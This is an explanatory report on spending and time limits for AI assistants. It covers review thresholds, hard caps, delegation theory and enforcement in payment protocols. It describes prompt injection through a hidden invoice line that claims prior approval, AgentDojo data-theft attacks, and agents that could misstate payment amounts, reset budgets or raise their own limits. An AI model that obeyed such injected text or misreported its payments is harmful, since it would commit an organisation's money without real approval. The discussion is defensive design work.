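# Limits on the money and time that AI assistants can commit, and when a person must review

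## What approval limits are and how they reach AI assistants

An approval limit is the most a person may commit on an organisation's behalf without someone else's approval. Companies, universities and governments set these limits for their staff, and some now set them for AI assistants too. In this report, an AI assistant is a program that runs on a large language model and can take actions as well as answer questions, such as filing a claim, paying a supplier or changing a calendar. A commitment is any act that binds a person or an organisation to pay money or give time, now or later.

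The word "approve" can cover a wide range of ordinary requests. An employee might claim $640 for a work trip, a manager might ask for a pay rise of $200 a month for someone on her team, and a project lead might want a weekly one-hour meeting for eight people.

Approving the expense claim commits the organisation to a single payment of $640. The employee has usually spent the money already, so the approver decides who bears the cost. A mistaken payment can be recovered, though awkwardly. The pay rise has the smallest figure on its form, but the organisation owes that $200 every month until someone changes the salary again. This comes to $2,400 in the first year and $12,000 over five, before employer taxes and pension contributions. The meeting produces no invoice, but it takes eight hours of working time a week, or about 400 hours over a year of fifty working weeks (how to price those hours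 is a separate problem), and that time cannot be recovered.

The money an assistant commits for its user is also separate from the cost of running the assistant, which is what its operator pays for computing and for use of the model. People use the word "budget" for both, but this report does not cover running costs.

### How organisations limit their staff

The basic instrument is the delegation of authority: an organisation's written rule on who may commit it, to what, and up to what value. The University of Auckland's *Financial Delegations Policy* has the usual shape. Its levels for operating spending, slightly shortened, are these:

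| Single transaction (NZ$, before sales tax) | Who may approve it |
|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | Staff at level 3 of the university's structure |
| Up to 100,000 | Staff at level 2 |
| Up to 500,000 | Deans, the University Librarian, the Chief Digital Officer and certain directors |
| Up to 1,000,000 | Deputy vice-chancellors, the Chief Financial Officer and one further director |
| Above 1,000,000 | The Vice-Chancellor, within the budget that the Council approved |

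Staff must obtain approval before they commit the university. The limits in the table apply to a single transaction, so the policy also forbids dividing what is really one commitment into several purchase orders or invoices that each fit under a limit. A commitment that runs over several financial years needs an approver with authority for the whole amount. If payroll worked the same way, a manager would need authority for the full cost of the pay rise, not just for $200.

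Pay often follows different rules from other spending, though. The University of Waikato's *Financial Authority Policy* covers goods and services and leaves every staff appointment to the Director of People and Capability. The School of Professional Studies' *Expenditures Approval Policy* (2017) applies to most expenses above $2,500 per transaction, but to teaching salaries above $1,000. *Approval Authorization Levels* (2025), from the university BAU, sets out four levels and gives Level 4 no authority over offers of employment at any salary. Limits on staff time are looser. One college's *Signature Authorization Guidelines* put work schedules and leave requests at the lowest of five levels, while a full-time faculty appointment needs the Chancellor's approval. The Auckland policy has no line for staff time in meetings, and the cost of the eight-person meeting would be below every limit in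 its table.

Value is only one possible trigger for review. Delegation letters from the Treasury let British government departments approve their own spending up to a limit, above which the Treasury must consent (HM Treasury, *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending*, 2026). The limit varies with the kind of spending. The Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* gives a range from £3 million, for guarantees and indemnities outside the normal course of business, down to £0 for spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive" (repercussive spending sets off costs elsewhere in government), so every case of that kind goes to the Treasury, however small. Under HM Treasury's *Delegated authority guidance*, a transaction that fails any of the agreed criteria falls into this class, and the department needs formal approval before it commits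 to anything. This seems a sensible model for assistants, but a person or some software must first notice that the case is unusual.

Separation of duties is the second instrument. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rules for federal agencies known as the Green Book, divides a transaction into authorising it, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the money or goods. No one person should control all of these. For the $640 claim, that means the traveller claims, a manager approves, a clerk pays and someone else reconciles the accounts. At Auckland, an expense report goes first to the budget holder and then to the claimant's line manager, and managers may not approve their own expenses or those of the person they report to. GAO concedes that two people who collude can defeat separation of duties.

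Canada's military divides spending approval by decision as well as by person. The Department of National Defence's *Expenditure Initiation and Commitment Control* (2020) distinguishes the authority to decide that a purchase is worth making, the authority to confirm that enough uncommitted money remains, and the authority to sign the contract. Staff check the balance and record the amount against the budget before anyone signs. If the price later rises, the original approver must review the purchase again and refer it to someone more senior if the new price exceeds the approver's authority. The distinction is useful for assistants because a spending limit is not a full substitute for any of the three decisions. A $300 purchase can be under the limit and still be pointless, or come after the budget has run out.

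Organisations also choose between approving an act beforehand and checking it afterwards. GAO calls these preventive and detective controls, and tells managers to consider preventive ones first because they are generally cheaper and protect better against fraud and improper payments. The value of a detective control depends on how quickly the error is corrected. Checking afterwards is therefore tolerable for the expense claim, worse for the pay rise, and nearly useless for the meeting.

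Even organisations whose approvers are all human don't review every payment beforehand. The University of Sussex's *Finance systems facilitated delegation framework with responsibilities* allows automatic authorisation when an invoice exceeds its approved order by £20 or less. The Department of National Defence allows "blanket" authority for repetitive, low-value purchases such as office supplies. The document must state the type of payment, the maximum amount, and the start and end dates, and someone must renew it each year. Blanket authority is a standing approval, which means consent given in advance to a class of future actions.

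### The four outcomes of an assistant's action

When an assistant is about to make a commitment, the rules can lead to one of four outcomes:

- The action runs, and no person decides on the individual case.
- The assistant asks the user, who agrees or declines. This request for consent just before the act is a confirmation.
- The action waits for an authorised approver, someone to whom the delegation of authority gives the decision.
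- The system refuses the action.

Designers can easily confuse asking the user for confirmation with getting an approver's permission. Someone shopping with her own money is both user and approver, so her "yes" is enough. An employee who tells an assistant to go ahead with a $3,000 laptop has confirmed only that she wants it. If she can approve only up to $500, the request still has to go to someone with the authority to approve it.

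The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four degrees of human involvement that roughly correspond to these outcomes. In the first, a person approves every action. In the second, the assistant needs approval at significant steps, such as making any payment. In the third, it needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount, or when something fails. In the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, so most of the practical debate concerns the second and third degrees.

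That predefined amount is a review threshold: the value above which an action waits for a person's decision. A hard cap is the value above which the system refuses the action and the assistant cannot proceed. The delegation tables for employees tend to hide the difference, because one number does both jobs. Auckland's NZ$50,000 is a ceiling for the level 3 manager and, for the university, the point at which the request moves up to level 2. With software, someone has to choose which of the two a number means. (How high to set a review threshold depends on the cost of a review and the cost of an error, and theory offers a formula.)

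Both can apply to each action or to a running total. A cumulative limit caps the total that one assistant, or several together, can commit over a period. Auckland has one at the top of its scale, where the Vice-Chancellor may approve individual unbudgeted capital proposals up to a total of NZ$10 million in a financial year.

Suppose an organisation gives its expense assistant a review threshold of $500 per claim, a hard cap of $5,000 per claim, and a cumulative limit of $3,000 a week on what it may approve alone. A $640 claim goes to a manager. The system refuses a $6,000 claim, and a person has to handle it by some other route. The assistant can approve six claims of $480 in a week, for a total of $2,880, but not a seventh, which would bring the total to $3,360. Without the cumulative limit, it could approve a hundred such claims in an afternoon, and the organisation would owe $48,000 even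 though each claim was below the review threshold.

NHIMG, a trade site and not a strong source, recommends much the same controls for AI spending: a maximum per transaction, daily or monthly caps, a list of permitted merchants or categories, and stated conditions that require human approval. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which ties what a particular assistant may do to the company's existing delegation policy. Copying an employee's row from the approval table into such a profile is an obvious start but probably not enough, because the table relies on things that employees do and software may not.

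### What changes when software holds the authority

The most obvious difference between a clerk and an AI assistant is speed. A clerk who misunderstands the hotel allowance may approve forty bad claims before the month-end review catches the mistake. An assistant with the same misunderstanding can approve every claim the organisation receives, so a month of payments will have been made by the time of that review.

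An AI assistant's errors also resemble one another, because it applies the same misreading everywhere. When twenty managers approve claims, they make different mistakes, so some cancel out and colleagues catch others. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett and colleagues, 2026) is guidance for COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations. It lists among the technology's basic traits that generative AI scales errors as readily as efficiency, and it recommends controls that stop small errors from spreading.

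GAO holds that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less open to human error. This is compatible with the position of Emett and colleagues, who contrast older automation, which follows fixed rules, with generative AI, whose output is probabilistic and can sound confident when it is wrong. They advise managers to treat that output as a claim that needs validation. Ordinary code can compare $640 with $500 correctly every time, but a language model can go wrong when judging whether a receipt shows a client dinner or a birthday party. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* summarises the resulting advice as matching review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use.

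An assistant can also read a limit too literally. If its rule is "approve requests up to $500" and a payroll form has "200" in the amount field, it approves the pay rise because 200 is less than 500. A manager would see the words "per month" and know that the rule was meant for another kind of request. IMDA calls the broader fault semantic misalignment, an incorrect interpretation of what the user intended. To prevent this particular error, the rule has to state its unit and period, and count a recurring payment over its whole expected life.

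Much of what restrains employees is not written in the delegation policy. Someone with a company card knows that she may not buy a sofa with it, even if the card would work. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* describes this as the difference between capability and authority. Professional norms and personal accountability maintain that difference among people, but software designers have to build it in through access controls and authorisation checks. If they don't, the system can do whatever its permissions technically allow.

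Text can also mislead an assistant. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it has to judge as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably separate the words that carry authority from the rest. A supplier could add a line to an invoice, in white type on a white page, stating that the finance director has already approved payment. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and IMDA lists it among the risks that assistants have because they are built on language models. Forged notes fool human clerks too, but a forger who finds wording that works on one assistant can try it on every organisation that uses the same product.

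Finally, an AI assistant can change slightly and keep its authority without anyone granting it again. Emett and colleagues point out that models, prompts and the data behind them change frequently, sometimes because a vendor releases an update. At Auckland, by contrast, a delegation takes effect only when the individual has received and accepted it in writing.

### Assistants that request and assistants that approve

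How much approval limits matter depends on whether the assistant requests commitments or approves them. A requesting assistant prepares a commitment for its user, for example by filling in an expense form, drafting the case for a pay rise, or proposing a meeting time. If it makes a mistake, an approver may still catch the bad request. An approving assistant decides on requests from other people or other assistants, so when it approves one by mistake, the money or time is committed.

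Requesting and approving a commitment are not always clearly separate in real systems. A shopping assistant with a stored payment card requests and commits in one step, so the card's limits take the place of an approver. Many organisations also have a role between requester and approver. In the Sussex framework, for example, some people recommend commitments to a final decision maker. An assistant can fill that role while a person makes the decision, though only evidence from practice can show whether the person really decides.

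Separation of duties strongly applies to AI assistants. If the same assistant drafts and approves an employee's claim, the claimant's side is authorising the payment, whatever the limits are. Using two separate assistants is better, but if both run on the same model and read the same doctored receipt, they may well make the same mistake, even without collusion. Where separation is impractical, GAO expects managers to design other controls to cover the risk.

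Someone must also be accountable for the result. Emett and colleagues ask for a named owner for each tool, with the authority to change it and accountability for its outcomes. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, lets its staff delegate certain actions but never accountability, and requires approvers to understand what their approval means. It is hard to see how an AI assistant could understand this in the sense the laboratory intends. The laboratory also bars anyone from delegating more responsibility than they hold. On that principle, an employee who may approve $500 cannot give her assistant authority over $5,000, even if the payment system would accept the instruction.

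## How theory sets the threshold for human review

A review threshold belongs at the value where a person's review starts to save more than it costs. The calculation uses five quantities:

- v is the value of the action, such as $640 for an expense claim.
- p is the probability that the action is wrong.
- λ is the share of the value that the organisation loses if the action is wrong.
- d is the chance that a reviewer catches the error.
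- c is the cost of one review, including the cost of the delay.

Without a review, the organisation can expect to lose pλv on the action. A reviewer prevents a fraction d of that loss, so a review saves pλdv on average and pays when pλdv exceeds c. The threshold is the value at which the two are equal:

v* = c / (pλd)

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $6, the assistant gets 2% of claims wrong, the organisation loses half the money on a wrong claim, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Then pλd is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008, and the threshold is $6 / 0.008 = $750. Reviewing the $640 claim would save $5.12 on average and cost $6, so the assistant may as well approve it alone. Reviewing the $200-a-month pay rise is worth $96 if v is the $12,000 that the rise costs over five years, although $200 by itself is well below the threshold.

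Now suppose that the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors. Each review still costs $6 but prevents half as much loss, so the threshold doubles to $1,500 and the organisation should review fewer claims. The higher threshold does not mean that the assistant is safer. On a $1,000 claim, the organisation still expects to lose $10 without a review, but a review would cost $6 and save only $4. The organisation therefore needs a better review or a lower hard cap.

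A similar calculation gives the hard cap. Suppose a trained clerk can handle a claim from scratch for $16, with almost no errors. A claim that goes through the assistant and a reviewer costs $6 plus the losses from errors the reviewer misses, which average (1 − d)pλv. Once that total passes $16, the system should leave the claim to the clerk.

| | Reviewer catches 80% of errors | Reviewer catches 40% of errors |
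|---|---|---|
| Review threshold | $750 | $1,500 |
| Average saving from reviewing a $1,000 claim | $8 | $4 |
| Average loss remaining after review of a $5,000 claim | $10 | $30 |
| Hard cap | $5,000 | about $1,670 |

With the poor reviewer, review is worthwhile only for claims between $1,500 and about $1,670. If the reviewer caught fewer than 37.5% of the errors, it would not be worthwhile for any claim. (The value of d is an empirical matter, and experiments with human reviewers give some idea of it.)

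### Where the simple rule fails

The formula uses the same error rate for large and small claims. Large claims may well go wrong more often, since they are usually more complicated and offer a cheat more to gain. Suppose that an organisation measures an error rate of 2% on claims of about $250, and that the true rate rises in proportion to value, reaching 6% at $750. The saving from a review then grows with the square of the value, and the threshold drops from $750 to about $430. If the organisation applied the 2% rate to all claims, it would approve claims between $430 and $750 without the review they need.

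Some losses are also irreversible. A λ of 0.5 might suit an expense claim, but λ is 1 for the hours lost in a needless meeting. With the other inputs unchanged, the threshold then falls to $375 worth of time. λ can also exceed 1. For example, a $100 order for the wrong part might stop a production line for a day, but it would never reach a reviewer under a threshold based on price. A governance proposal for finance, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), therefore defines an agent's authority by several properties besides the size of the decision, including how reversible the action is, how long human oversight takes, and how exposed outside parties are.

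Delay can have the opposite effect, making a review cost more than it saves on an invoice of any size. Suppose a supplier offers a 1% discount for same-day payment, and a review takes until the next day. The review now costs $6 plus 0.01v and still saves only 0.008v, so the organisation needs a faster reviewer rather than a different threshold.

Correlated errors are a more serious problem. A thousand claims of $480, with the same p and λ as before, have an expected loss of $4,800 whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, about twenty claims go wrong and the loss will be near that figure. But if the errors would all come from one misreading of the policy, and there is a 2% chance of that misreading, the organisation will probably lose nothing but could lose $240,000. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it is applied to one action at a time.

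It also undervalues review when claims share errors. Reviewing a single $480 claim saves $3.84 on average if its errors are independent of those in the other 999. If it shares its errors with them, an 80% chance of finding the misreading is worth up to $3,840. This is a good reason to review a random sample of small claims as they come in, even though none of them reaches the threshold.

Finally, reviewers have limited capacity. At five minutes per claim, a manager can review 96 claims in an eight-hour day. Suppose the assistant sends her 300 a day, all above $750. She can review the 96 with the most at stake, which raises the threshold. If the smallest of these is $1,400, the real cost of a review rises from $6 to $11.20, the saving from the review it displaces. Or she can rush through all 300 in about a minute and a half each, which lowers d.

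In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). A manager who approves whatever appears on her screen keeps formal authority but gives real authority to the assistant. This can easily happen when an organisation sets its review threshold without considering how many hours its reviewers have.

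### Delegating to an agent who wants to spend more

The analysis so far assumes that the assistant is neutral but makes mistakes. The economic theory of delegation deals instead with an agent who knows more than the principal (the person with the right to decide) and consistently wants to spend more than the principal does. The standard example is a division manager who wants a bigger division.

Bengt Holmström set out this problem formally in papers of 1977 and 1984. The principal cannot pay the agent for choosing well, so she names a set of permitted decisions and lets him pick from it. According to *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), Holmström proved that a best set exists, but he considered only unbroken ranges and did not work out what the best one looks like. *Relational Delegation* finds the best rule without limiting the set to unbroken ranges.

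In this model, the right size for a project is θ. The agent knows θ, while the principal knows only how likely each value is. Her loss from a project of size y is (y − θ)², and the agent's is (y − θ − b)², so he always wants b more than she does. If she asked him for θ and approved exactly that amount, he would exaggerate. If she discounted his requests, he would exaggerate further. Unless she promises to respect some of his wishes, she can learn only a rough range for θ, and the ranges get wider as the amounts grow. Large requests are therefore less credible than small ones, which is another reason for p to rise with v.

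Alonso and Matouschek show that a cap is often the best rule. The principal approves any request from the agent up to a set amount, and nothing larger. She spends b more than she would like on each small project, but the agent has no reason to hide what he knows about those projects.

Suppose the right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000, and the manager always wants to spend $1,000 more than that amount. The best cap is then $9,000. He spends $1,000 too much whenever the right amount is below $8,000. Above $8,000, he hits the cap and spends $9,000, which is what the principal would choose if she knew only that the right amount was between $8,000 and $10,000. The root-mean-square error is about $930 with this cap, $1,000 with no cap, and $2,890 if she ignores him and always spends $5,000. The best cap is lower when the manager's bias is larger. If he wants to spend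 an extra $3,000, the best cap is $7,000, and if he wants to spend an extra $5,000 or more, she does best to fix the amount at $5,000.

The result depends on how the right amounts are distributed. Let F(θ) be the probability that the right amount is θ or less, and f(θ) its density. A cap is optimal if F(θ) + b·f(θ) rises throughout the range. If the expression falls throughout, the principal should ignore the agent and fix one amount. That happens when the bias is large and small needs are much more common than large ones. When the bias is small, a cap is almost always optimal. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007), the published version of the paper, gives this result for any smooth distribution. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) likewise finds that an unbroken range of permitted decisions is best when the two parties' preferences are aligned enough.

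The principal must also keep her promise to approve requests within the cap, even though she can see that they are $1,000 too high. If she starts to trim them, the manager will go back to exaggerating. In the 2004 model, a principal who cannot keep such a promise does better with a short menu of fixed amounts. Software makes the promise easier to keep because it applies the same cap every time.

Halac and Yared (2016) add a reviewer in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*. The principal can pay for an audit that reveals the right amount with certainty. If the audit is cheap enough, the best rule is what they call a threshold with an escape clause. The agent can spend freely up to the threshold. If the threshold constrains him badly enough, he asks for an audit and receives the right amount. Capital budgeting in companies often works this way, as do sales discounts that need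 a supervisor's approval above a certain percentage.

Halac and Yared find that the principal should never audit everything, however cheap the audit is. Auditing the large requests also stops managers from passing off small needs as large ones, so the small requests don't need their own audit. The simple formula also leaves small actions unaudited, but only because they aren't worth the $6.

When audits are more expensive, the model can produce a rule under which the principal audits only mid-sized requests and lets the largest through. This saves on audits, but she has to allow the largest spenders far too much, so that the managers in the middle would rather be audited than imitate them. The rule works only if she can commit to outcomes she will later regret. If she can't, the escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile at all. That is reassuring for organisations with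 ordinary approval tables, though the model assumes that the auditor never makes a mistake, and a real reviewer's d is below 1.

These results also depend on other assumptions. Most of this literature, as the economist Kleiner notes, treats the decision as a single number, but an assistant that books a training course commits both a fee and several people's time. A plain cap may no longer be best if the agent has to work to find out the right amount, because forbidding the amount it would choose by default can push it to investigate.

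*Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) shows that the best contract can require tedious forms for certain choices even if the forms are pure waste. An AI assistant can complete a form in seconds, so an organisation that relies on tedium to discourage large requests will probably see more of them.

The theory fits some uses of AI assistants better than others. An assistant has no career to advance by running a bigger department, but it may pass along requests from an employee who wants too much. A cap suits that case well. An assistant that approves purchases is harder to fit into the model, because it often knows less than the manager about whether a purchase is useful. The manager delegates to it to save her time, which is the c of the simple formula. If it errs in both directions, a cap limits the size of its errors without correcting for any bias.

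### Fixed ceilings and confidence-based review

A fixed threshold applies equally to every $640 claim, even though some claims are riskier than others. People therefore disagree about whether the limit should depend on the assistant's confidence.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose "bounded action authority" for customer-facing AI agents that can issue refunds, change credit limits or settle disputes. Each agent has a ceiling on the value of any action it may take alone, however confident it is. They describe the ceiling as hard, but it works as a review threshold because actions above it go to a human approver. An agent that executes its decisions directly gets a lower ceiling than one that only drafts them. People outside the team that builds the agent must review each ceiling. The proposal also includes a rolling cumulative limit,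 and a breach stops the agent from acting alone until someone has investigated.

Aldridge and Krawciw's best argument for a ceiling is that an agent can be confident and wrong. It may misread an ambiguous message from a customer as a request to close the account, and be quite sure of its reading. A confidence test won't stop it, but a ceiling limits the damage. They also want the total monitored across agents that share an underlying model, since one update from the vendor could change all of them at once. They support the ceiling with publicised chatbot incidents rather than a test. Their simulations cover other matters, such as trading and fraud models whose behaviour drifts.

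The formula supports choosing claims for review by risk. For example, one $640 claim might have a clear receipt and a 0.1% chance of being wrong, while another has no receipt and a 10% chance. Reviewing the first saves about 26 cents on average, and reviewing the second saves $25.60. Under a fixed threshold of $750, a person would review neither. If the organisation knew p, the chance of error, for each claim, it could review the second and skip the first, even if the first were for $10,000.

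*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a rule like this, in which more severe actions require greater confidence that they meet all the conditions of the delegation. With the illustrative inputs, an assistant would need to be about 97.7% sure of a $640 claim to approve it alone, and 99.7% sure of a $5,000 one.

The error rate, p, is hard to estimate. If the assistant estimates its own error rate at 0.2% when it is actually 2%, the formula gives a threshold of $7,500 instead of $750. Some evidence suggests that errors in this direction are likely. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether five leading models could estimate the budget they would need to finish a task, in four environments. Their estimates were too optimistic, and they were slow to detect that they were failing. Good performance on the task did not guarantee good estimates. The test did not cover payment errors, so it is only indirect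 evidence about expense claims.

Measurements taken inside the model may be a better signal than its stated confidence. For fraud decisions, Aldridge and Krawciw recommend a confidence test based on measurements made before the model produces an answer, such as how widely it spreads probability over the possible outputs. They regard a model's stated confidence as unreliable, and a fraudster can learn to manipulate it by trying many transactions. When the internal measure falls well below its normal range, the transaction goes to a person. They want to keep this test separate from the ceiling, because the test measures the model's confidence and the ceiling limits how much a single error can cost.

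*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) rules out raising an agent's limit because of a good track record. In its design, authority can move up and down beneath a fixed ceiling, but only a fresh grant from the user can raise the ceiling. Otherwise, an agent that can produce the evidence of its own reliability could raise its own ceiling. For example, an expense assistant could build up a spotless record on $20 taxi receipts that shows very little about how it handles a $4,000 invoice. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* is slightly less strict. It allows good performance to support a higher limit, but a person must approve the change, and the new limit must expire unless someone recertifies it.

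*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) falls between the two positions. It limits the value of a trading agent's orders, the number of orders in a period and the loss in a day, and allows these limits to vary with the current level of assurance about the agent.

For spending, the most defensible rule is probably a fixed ceiling with a confidence test below it. Every claim above the ceiling goes to a reviewer, as does any smaller claim that fails the test. A needless review wastes $6, while wrongly skipping the review of a $5,000 claim forgoes an average saving of $40. The advantage of reviewing every large claim shrinks when reviewers are overloaded, because needless reviews take time from useful ones. An organisation with overloaded reviewers therefore has reason to want good estimates of p, and should test them against claims that people have checked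 independently.

### Money committed before the results are known

All of these rules assume that a reviewer could recognise a bad decision at the time, but for some spending nobody can. An advertising campaign may look sensible on the day an assistant buys it, and the sales figures that would show whether it was a good purchase arrive later. In the formula, d is close to zero at first, so reviewing each purchase achieves little and the organisation needs a tighter limit on total spending.

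In the opinion column *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, Popov, a media executive, proposes a separate "risk budget", the most that an agent may commit to an untested change before it shows agreed evidence or obtains new approval. Suppose that a brand gives an agent $200,000, the agent moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of advertising, and the first useful sales data take 48 hours to arrive. By then the agent has committed $48,000 to a change that nobody has assessed, while staying well within its overall budget. Popov sets the risk budget in this example at $12,000. At $1,000 an hour the agent would reach that limit after 12 hours and have to wait another 36 for the data, or it could spend $250 an hour and continue until the data arrived.

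He attaches conditions to the idea. The parties agree beforehand on what will count as evidence, and the agent's own confidence score does not qualify. The waiting period has to suit the goal, since 48 hours is too short to judge a car or a mortgage. The agent pauses if the evidence is late. It cannot restart the count by moving the money to another channel or handing it to a second agent, and it should not earn any reward for using up the allowance. This last condition may be hard to meet because, as Popov points out, a vendor that takes a share of the spending earns less whenever its agent pauses.

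The same reasoning applies to expense claims if the first real check is the monthly reconciliation of the accounts. An assistant allowed to approve $3,000 a week can commit about $13,000 before that check. If the organisation will risk only $6,000, it has to reconcile every two weeks or cut the weekly limit to a little under $1,400.

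## Where technical specifications enforce the limit

A limit has no effect unless software checks the assistant's next action against it and can block that action. Organisations can put this check in four places: the assistant's instructions, the code of the application that runs the assistant, the payment credential (the card number or token that moves the money), and a ledger of budgets that several assistants share. The choice matters most when the language model makes a mistake or follows a forged note on an invoice, because the limit then has to hold regardless of what the model outputs.

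### Four places for a limit

The easiest place to set a limit is in the model's instructions. The operator writes "ask a manager before approving anything over $500", and the model reads this along with the rest of its input. Models usually follow such an instruction, but not reliably, and nothing else stops the payment when they don't. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that an approval rule in a prompt is not equivalent to the same rule in software outside the model, because a model can ignore or override its prompt.

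Application code is stronger because the model doesn't pay anyone itself. The model produces a request, such as "pay this supplier $6,000", and ordinary code carries it out or refuses. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that also controls which requests the model can make. For example, the library hides the tool for proposing a refund from a refund agent until the agent has verified the customer's identity. If the model calls the tool by name anyway, the code returns an error before anything happens.

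To test this kind of enforcement separately from the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's request directly into the agent's sequence of actions, as if the model had already been fooled. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and attacks, enforcement cut the success rate of data-theft attacks from between 75% and 100% to zero. The share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The attacks concerned data more than spending, but the result supports the general case for checks outside the model.

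A limit enforced in code can still fail if the assistant has another route to the money or supplies the figures that the code checks. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that addresses both problems for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. The checking code reads the amount and recipient from the payment it is about to sign, because an agent asked to describe the payment could declare $40 and submit $4,000. Running totals of spending are kept in storage that the agent can't write to, so it can't reset its own budget. Wang acknowledges that the guarantee fails if the agent can reach the signing function directly.

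A spending limit built into the payment credential holds even if an attacker controls the whole application, because the payment provider refuses any charge over the limit. But the limit covers only that credential. Detecting that ten different assistants have each made a $480 payment in one afternoon requires a shared ledger.

| Place | What still holds if the model errs | How the limit can fail anyway |
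|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nothing | The model misreads or disregards them |
| Application code | The code refuses requests over the limit | The assistant has another route to the money, or supplies false figures |
| Payment credential | No charge exceeds the credential's maximum | Someone issues too many credentials, or the purchase is within the maximum but wrong |
| Shared ledger | The total stays under the cumulative limit | A commitment bypasses the ledger, or two requests read the same balance |

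A payment credential cannot limit the $200 pay rise or the weekly meeting. Those limits have to be built into the payroll or calendar software, or into a ledger that counts future salary and staff hours.

Fireblocks, a company that holds digital currency for businesses and signs their payments, documents an agent that buys access to online services and pays per request. The agent depends almost entirely on external spending limits. According to the documentation, "the agent enforces no spending limit of its own". Its code has no cap per payment, hour or day, so the agent pays whatever the merchant quotes if the account has enough money and no rule forbids the payment.

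The customer sets the limits in policy rules at Fireblocks, whose systems sign every payment. The customer can cap each payment, cap the total per hour or day, list the permitted recipients, and require a person's approval above a threshold. The agent also cannot spend more than its account holds. If the account holds $200 and the caps are $1 per payment and $20 per hour, a malfunctioning agent would need ten hours to empty it. Without the hourly cap, the agent could empty the account in minutes with 200 payments of $1, and without either cap, it could do so with a single payment.

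With fifty such agents, each with its own account, the company could lose $10,000 before anyone refilled the accounts, so someone still has to add up the separate limits. The payments are irreversible, which is a reason to keep the balances small. Fireblocks also advises customers to require two approvers for any change to the rules. Otherwise, one person could quietly raise every agent's limit.

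### The allowance in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe for buying through an assistant, puts the limit in the payment credential. When a buyer checks out in ChatGPT, OpenAI sends her card details and an "allowance" to the merchant's payment provider. The provider returns a token that works only within the allowance, and OpenAI passes the token to the merchant to complete the sale.

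The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* defines six fields for the allowance, all required. The values below are for a made-up purchase of a $480 training course with 10% sales tax.

| Field | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| reason | one_time | The token covers one purchase; the protocol supports no other value |
| max_amount | 52800 | The merchant can charge at most $528.00 |
| currency | usd | The maximum is in US dollars |
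| merchant_id | training_co | Only this merchant can use the token |
| checkout_session_id | cs_course_01 | The token works only for this basket |
| expires_at | 2026-10-09T12:00:00Z | The token stops working at noon (UTC) on 9 October |

These definitions come from documentation whose examples use the 30 January 2026 version. The 29 September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* has the same six fields.

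The maximum is a whole number of the currency's smallest unit, which is one cent for dollars and one yen for Japanese yen. A developer who multiplied every price by 100 would set the right maximum in dollars but authorise 100 times the intended amount in yen. The protocol doesn't convert currencies, so an organisation with a budget in euros has to convert it before setting a maximum in another currency.

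The allowance limits the merchant more than the assistant. In OpenAI's example, the maximum is the checkout total, and the assistant helped put that basket together. If the assistant picks a $900 course by mistake, the maximum becomes $900 plus tax. The user then has to catch the error when confirming the purchase, or a separate budget has to block it.

The max_amount field sets a hard cap on one payment. The allowance has no field for a review threshold or a cumulative limit, so ten tokens for ten courses would all be valid. But the allowance covers only a single purchase, so a merchant cannot use the token to collect a second month of a subscription.

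### Open and closed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases that the assistant makes while the user is away, which a one-time allowance handles poorly. Google announced it in September 2025, and work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The names below come from version 0.2, dated April 2026. Older descriptions may use the different names from version 0.1.

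AP2 assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the transaction as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. Ordinary code has to do all the checking. The user gives consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.

A mandate is a signed record of what the user has consented to. A checkout mandate, which covers the goods, goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the money, goes to the companies that supply and process the payment. Either kind can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one final basket or one exact payment, while an open mandate sets conditions that a later purchase must meet.

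If the user is present, she sees the final basket, which the merchant has already signed, and signs both closed mandates herself. Each mandate contains a hash of the basket, a short code computed from its text that changes if anyone alters the text. The agent therefore cannot show her one basket and pay for another.

If she will be away, the procedure has five steps:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
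2. The user reads the conditions on the trusted surface and signs. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other program can use them.
3. The agent finds a basket that seems to fit, and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent signs closed mandates with its own key and sends them along with the open ones.
5. The merchant checks the goods against the user's conditions, and the payment companies check the money. A condition that their software doesn't recognise counts as a failure.

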